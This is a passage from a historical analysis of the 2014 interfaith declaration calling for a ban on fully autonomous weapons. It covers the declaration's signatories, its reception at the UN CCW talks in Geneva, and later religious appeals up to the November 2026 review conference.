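D'Costa also warned that killer robots would push humanity away from the shared moral norms that hold people together "despite all human limitations". He seems to have meant that a society that hands killing to machines loses something even when the machines hit the right targets. A sceptic could reply that societies have already survived much mechanised killing. D'Costa did not explain what Catholic campaigners could add to the Holy See's own delegation. One plausible answer is that they could join a coalition and press governments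 publicly, which is harder for a diplomat.

### Tutu and the other churches

Desmond Tutu, the retired Anglican archbishop of Cape Town, heads the list, as he had headed the 2008 letter on cluster bombs. PAX led its November announcement with his name but quoted only Struyk and Henríquez. There is no sign that Tutu helped write the declaration or campaigned for it.

Tutu had signed a similar appeal that spring. On 12 May 2014, the day before the first CCW expert meeting opened, a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners called for a pre-emptive ban. Common Dreams (2014) published the full statement with the names of 14 individuals and five organisations. Tutu was the only cleric among the individuals, who also included Jody Williams, Shirin Ebadi, Lech Walesa and F.W. de Klerk, South Africa's last president under apartheid. The organisations included a Quaker body, the American Friends Service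 Committee.

Sources differ on the number of laureates. The campaign's press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014), mentions six organisations, which would make 20 laureates, so Common Dreams seems to be missing one. By November Wareham was telling delegates that "more than 20" laureates had joined, but the campaign's summary of her speech, *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 13-14 November* (2014), gives 20.

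The laureates wrote more carefully than PAX did. Before arguing against the weapons, they set out the case for them: machines do not tire or panic, keep soldiers out of danger and may cost less. They wrote that the obstacles to holding anyone responsible "are huge", whereas the declaration rules out accountability altogether. Tutu signed both, which suggests that he was backing the cause rather than checking each legal claim, as is probably true of most people who sign appeals.

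The laureates also complained that the debate had been almost entirely among scientists, ethicists, lawyers and soldiers, with "virtually no public discussion" of the weapons' morality. An appeal from religious leaders was one way to start that discussion.

Besides Tutu, leaders of several other churches signed the declaration. They included Antje Jackelén, archbishop of Uppsala and head of the Church of Sweden, and K.G. Hammar, a retired archbishop of the same church. The Anglican archbishops Daniel Deng Bul Yak of South Sudan and Henri Isingoma of Congo also signed, along with the Old Catholic archbishop Joris Vercammen of Utrecht and Safwat El Baiady, president of the Protestant Churches in Egypt. Another signatory, Kjell Magne Bondevik, was a Lutheran pastor and former prime minister of Norway.

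Some institutional signatures may represent far more people than any of these. The general secretary of the Lutheran World Federation signed for it, and national councils of churches signed in the United States, India, Nigeria, Sweden and Tonga. But PAX's list does not show whether any of these bodies voted on the declaration or consulted their member churches. It lists Vakhtang Kipshidze with the words "Russian Orthodox Church (Moscow Patriarchate)" but no office, so it would be a mistake to read his signature as the patriarchate's position.

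### How interfaith it was

Only three of the 107 people clearly represent a religion other than Christianity: Halyale Wimalarathana Thero, a Buddhist monk in Geneva; Awraham Soetendorp, a rabbi in The Hague; and Sayed Jawad al-Khoei, secretary general of a Shia Muslim foundation based in London. The two Unitarian Universalists belong to a movement that grew out of Protestantism but does not require Christian belief. No Hindu or Sikh leader signed, nor did any identifiable Sunni leader, although most Muslims are Sunni. The 2008 cluster munitions letter also had mostly Christian signatures, but it included Hindu, Sikh, Jain and Taoist ones.

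This is a little surprising, because in May 2014 Struyk had said that Islamic groups reacted positively to the plan, and PAX had just dropped "Christi" from its name, reportedly to make such partnerships easier. The Quakers, whom she mentioned alongside them, did sign, with two individuals and two organisations.

The organisations make the appeal somewhat broader. Religions for Peace is a worldwide coalition of different religious communities, and the Global Network of Religions for Children also works across faiths. Zen Peacemakers Aotearoa is a Buddhist group in New Zealand, and the Mexican movement Iglesias por la Paz describes itself as interreligious. Two more, an exhibition about survivors of the atomic bombs and an Indian forum for peace and secularism, do not appear to be religious bodies, and nearly all the rest are Christian.

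Religions for Peace has Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and Buddhist members, but its secretary general, William Vendley, could sign the declaration without asking them. The organization's signature therefore may not show that its members supported the ban. A personal signature from one imam or Hindu teacher would arguably have been stronger evidence of support in those communities.

The campaigners had a legal reason to want a broad range of signatories. Under the Martens Clause, which PAX had already invoked, the "dictates of the public conscience" count when no treaty covers a weapon. In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that statements by experts reflect that conscience "even better than surveys do", and cited religious leaders among those calling for a ban. PAX's list is decent evidence of what Christian peace workers and a fair number of church leaders thought, but it hardly represents the views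 of the world's Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. Even the Christian signatories were drawn heavily from people whom Pax Christi and the World Council of Churches already knew.

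## The declaration at the Geneva talks, and what followed, 2014 to 2026

José Henríquez of Pax Christi International presented the declaration on Thursday 13 November 2014 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, where the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had booked a room from 2 to 3 p.m. Reaching Critical Will's *2014 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* lists another side event, on drones and the protection of civilians, which ran in Room XXV until 2:45 p.m. and would have interested many of the same diplomats.

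Henríquez also shared the hour with two groups from the campaign, Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons*, a detailed account of the meeting, has one sentence on the declaration before describing those groups' call for more work on meaningful human control. Reaching Critical Will belongs to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a co-founder of the campaign. The other accounts of the launch come from PAX and the campaign. None of these accounts gives the number of delegates who came or any delegate's opinion of the declaration.

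Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, raised the declaration in the main meeting later that day. "Today you received a call to action from more than 70 faith leaders," she told delegates (Wareham, 2014, *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*). She cited it as one of several signs that the campaign was growing, along with a Canadian robotics company's pledge not to help develop the weapons. She then made three requests that did not depend on the declaration: deeper discussion of meaningful human control, descriptions from states of their existing weapons that detect and attack targets, and a wider range of voices at the next meeting.

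Wareham must have given her speech on 13 November, the date on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' web page about it, because she was still hoping for a decision that governments took on the 14th. The file of the speech is dated 16 November, two days after the meeting ended.

### A decision already in sight

On 14 November the treaty's members agreed by consensus to meet again from 13 to 17 April 2015. Governments had been moving towards that decision for weeks, although a reader could easily connect it with the declaration, because Struyk's post the following week included the declaration and reported the decision as good news.

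According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Indonesia had told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 7 October that the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing states, supported continued deliberations. On the day of the launch, Human Rights Watch (2014) told delegates that a new mandate looked likely and that they were now debating whether to meet for four or five days and whether to have documentation. The United States wanted at least five days, Meier (2014) said in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. Reaching Critical Will counted twenty speakers on the subject, most in favour of continuing. Russia doubted whether the talks should go on, and India saw no need to change the mandate.

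The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) nevertheless described "stark divisions" among the states at the meeting. The states probably disagreed about where the talks should lead, since even the sceptics let them continue.

Any difference the declaration made that week would have been to the terms of the mandate, which PAX wanted to be stronger than the year before. They hardly changed. The chair, Ambassador Remigiusz Henczel of Poland, proposed five days of informal discussion with documentation, and nobody objected. The text that governments adopted allowed "up to five days", at most one more than before, and did not mention documentation. As in 2014, the chair of the experts' meeting would report under his or her own responsibility.

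### What governments said, and did not say

No government is known to have cited the declaration, either that November or at the experts' meeting in April 2015.

The evidence is firmest for the Holy See and the United States, whose main speeches at both meetings survive in full and do not mention the declaration. Meier could easily have mentioned it on the day of the launch, when he praised non-governmental organisations as "an integral part of our process", even where his government disagreed with them. For other states, the evidence is mostly summaries. Reaching Critical Will reported no reference to the declaration in November, and *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), which covers the April meeting country by country, includes none either. Summaries can leave out a passing remark, but Wareham had good reason to record a government quoting religious leaders in support of her campaign,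 so she is unlikely to have missed a prominent reference.

She did not list the declaration among the campaign's own contributions in April either, although she listed four members' publications and three side events. She credited the World Council of Churches, which had appealed for more signatures that month, with helping to generate interest in the meeting. The council's representative also said from the floor that delegates had heard very little from states that could not acquire the weapons and were "on the receiving end". The declaration does not make this point, which the council was well placed to raise because it had member churches in many such countries.

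Delegates at the April meeting had a good opportunity to use the declaration, because they spent much of their time on the Martens Clause and its appeal to the public conscience. Greece asked how states could turn their ethical discomfort into law. It said the clause was the only legal principle that came to mind, but doubted that it was enough. In Wareham's summary, no delegate cites the list of religious leaders as evidence of the public conscience.

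Ghana came closest to the signatories' language when it spoke of human dignity and the "basic sanctity of humanity". Diplomats and campaigners had been using such words for at least a year, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Ghana drew on the declaration.

The number of governments supporting a ban doesn't show that the declaration had an effect either. *Time to Move From Talk to Action on Killer Robots* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015), issued as the April meeting opened, listed five: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. According to the campaign, all five had taken that position at the May 2014 meeting, six months before the declaration's launch.

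Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them during the week. Bolivia argued that states should not delegate decisions about the right to life, and Palestine feared for civilians and expected an arms race. Palestine had first spoken on the subject on 13 November 2014, the day the declaration was launched, but the annual meeting also opened that day. The declaration may have reached any of the three governments, but there is no evidence that it did.

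Governments were much further apart on what to do. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, reported wide agreement that controlling the weapons was important, but none on how to do it. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, 18 showed interest in "meaningful human control". France found the phrase too vague, and India said its doubts had deepened since the previous year. Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, called itself "equally confused". The United States preferred to talk about human judgment, which people exercise when they develop and buy a weapon as well as when they use it. That standard is easier to meet, because a commander need not approve each target.

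No state said that it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and Israel openly kept the option of doing so. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans to acquire them, yet would not support a ban. The American position had not changed since the launch. Meier had said in November that it was premature to decide where the talks should lead, and *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (Meier, 2015) repeated this almost word for word.

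### The Holy See's own course

The declaration was a mostly Christian appeal organised by a Catholic network, so it might have influenced the Holy See more than any other government. The Holy See spoke about the weapons before, during and after the launch, and its speeches allow a rough test of that influence.

At the first Geneva talks, in May 2014, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi said that even well-programmed machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. According to Vatican Radio's text, he argued that such decisions call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program. He added that soldiers' natural aversion to killing sometimes leads them to show mercy, and he thought that even a machine that obeyed the law of war would lack that aversion. He also expected that other countries would copy the weapons once large states had built them, and that war would become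 too easy for a side that suffered no casualties.

The speech contains most of the arguments in the declaration, which came half a year later. It does not explicitly call for a ban, but the campaign counted the Holy See as a supporter of one from that meeting on. Tomasi urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had with blinding lasers, and the campaign may have taken that as an endorsement of a ban.

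On the day of the launch, Tomasi said little about autonomous weapons. In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (2014), he referred delegates to his May speech rather than repeat it, and asked them to renew the mandate and keep an official record of the statements and debates. The mandate they adopted doesn't provide for such a record. He spent more time on the bombing of towns and on armed drones, which he did not want the talks on autonomous weapons to crowd out.

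By April 2015 Tomasi was explicitly asking for a prohibition. This is the only change that could suggest the declaration had some effect, since it came after the launch and brought the Holy See's request closer to the signatories'. The details of his request suggest otherwise. In the text that Vatican Radio published, he wanted to prohibit weapons that can kill and also escape effective human control. He said his concern was "not so much" with autonomy as with that combination, whereas the declaration's signatories had objected to autonomy itself.

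His reasoning had also become more distinctive. He cited the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas on how meeting another person face to face awakens moral responsibility. He took the idea of prudence from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Prudence is the virtue of applying general principles to particular cases, and he thought it hard to translate into algorithms. He warned that armed robots feed a desire for omnipotence and would give rich countries an advantage over poor ones.

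His view of accountability moved further from the declaration's. In May 2014 he had called it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable. Now he said that the authority that sent the machine would clearly bear overall responsibility, but could always blame a bug or a failed radio link. That is a better argument than the signatories' claim that nobody can be held responsible, and he is unlikely to have drawn it from their text.

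The Holy See seems to have developed its position on its own. Tomasi's first speech shares a passage with PAX's background paper, which suggests some contact with PAX's research, but that contact would have come months before the launch.

### From a ban to a ban with exceptions

The talks became more formal but came little closer to a treaty. In November 2015 governments scheduled a third informal meeting for April 2016, according to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to the United Nations CCW* (2015). The campaign had wanted a Group of Governmental Experts, the body that CCW members normally set up for serious work on a weapon. The group existed by November 2017, when Human Rights Watch (2017) was urging states to give it at least four weeks in 2018 and to prepare for negotiations.

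Religious groups kept issuing appeals, but gradually changed what they asked for. In February 2021 the World Council of Churches, Pax Christi Northern California and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement, published "A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity". They still wanted governments to reject the development of fully autonomous weapons, but in the passages Ekklesia (2021) quoted, they also asked every UN member to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

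They also warned that police and border guards could use the weapons, and that machine learning tends to reproduce existing biases and so would harm vulnerable people most. The 2014 signatories had written almost entirely about war. The plea may have been addressed to all UN members because a treaty on the conduct of war is poorly suited to dealing with policing.

The demand changed more in 2023, when an interfaith group formed at a meeting in Costa Rica and fifteen organisations endorsed its appeal. According to the text on the World Council of Churches' website, they wanted to ban only autonomous weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control, and to regulate those with limited autonomy.

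A ban under the new wording would cover the Ukrainian test drones on two grounds, since they attacked people and nobody was watching. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is a less clear case, because it was apparently looking for an object and not for people. The ban would cover it only if choosing the petrol station beforehand was too little control over the attack, and Russia could argue that it was enough. The 2014 declaration would cover the drone either way, because the drone picked its own target.

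The newer demand is easier to defend in one respect, because a state can accept it and keep its automatic defences against incoming missiles without pretending that those weapons aren't autonomous. In 2014, PAX had to argue that such systems fell outside its definition.

Like the declaration, the appeal mixes moral principle with claims about technology. Its endorsers wrote that many AI scientists largely share their conviction that machines will never be conscious or feel emotions. Researchers dispute this, and the moral case doesn't depend on it, since someone could believe that a machine might one day be conscious and still not want it to decide whom to kill.

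The endorsers were all organisations, whereas Tutu had headed the list of signatories in 2014. Pax Christi International and the World Council of Churches endorsed the appeal, but PAX did not. Six of the fifteen organisations were from New Zealand, and two were national branches of the campaign. Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) described the fifteen as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim, although none of their names identifies a Muslim body.

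The appeal reached a group of experts that was deadlocked. According to Pax Christi International, 90 states by then wanted legally binding rules, and Russia led efforts to block progress at the May 2023 session. In 2014, only a handful of governments had supported a ban, and the campaigners' main problem was persuading others. By 2023 many governments were on their side, but the procedure let a single opponent stop them all, and another appeal to governments in general could do little about that.

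On 27 August 2024, the World Council of Churches held an interfaith dialogue in Geneva as a side event to the experts' meeting, with the campaign's support. The speakers came from Christianity, Islam, Soka Gakkai and the Baha'i faith, and all stressed the sanctity of human life. In 2014, Henríquez, a Catholic, had explained Buddhist and Islamic teaching on behalf of those religions. One of the 2024 speakers, the Nigerian Methodist Kolade Fadahunsi, belonged to the council's Commission of the Churches on International Affairs, which had signed the 2014 declaration.

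In April 2026, 20 religious leaders in the United States wrote to Congress. After years of deadlock, Congress was a sensible choice because it can restrict the American military without the consent of other governments. The next month Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. In it he warned that AI makes it easier to resort to violence, a concern Tomasi had raised in 2014. But the Pope was addressing Catholics everywhere, few of whom would have read a speech to the CCW.

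### The decision of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, a larger meeting to take stock of the treaty. They had before them a possible basis for a future instrument on autonomous weapons, as Travers (2026) described it in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. Around 100 countries, the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross wanted binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

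The conference nearly failed over procedure. Russian objections to the rules forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions, and on the last night diplomats spent hours arguing over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quoted the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, as saying that the 128 parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He explained that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". The choice of word probably matters, because governments that negotiate an instrument are usually taken to want a treaty, while they can elaborate one and still decide at the end to make it a set of voluntary guidelines. Reuters reported that the agreement left open which of these the instrument would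 be.

Thoeni called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The campaign called it "watered-down". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. In November 2014 the same body had agreed to up to five days of informal talks, with no commitment to produce anything. It has now committed to producing a document, though a state that dislikes it can still refuse consent in 2028.

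Thoeni also told AFP that the work should settle which weapons states can forbid under the law of war and which they can only regulate. The interfaith group had asked for the same division in 2023. It can't take much credit for the idea, because in that appeal it welcomed the governments that were already calling for specific prohibitions on systems that target people. Governments in Geneva are no longer discussing a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, which the 2014 declaration had called for.

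Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to move the work outside the CCW, an option that Ekelhof had described in early 2014. The roughly 100 supporters of binding rules could then write a treaty without Russia's consent. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join, at least at first, and their weapons are among those the signatories most wanted to stop.
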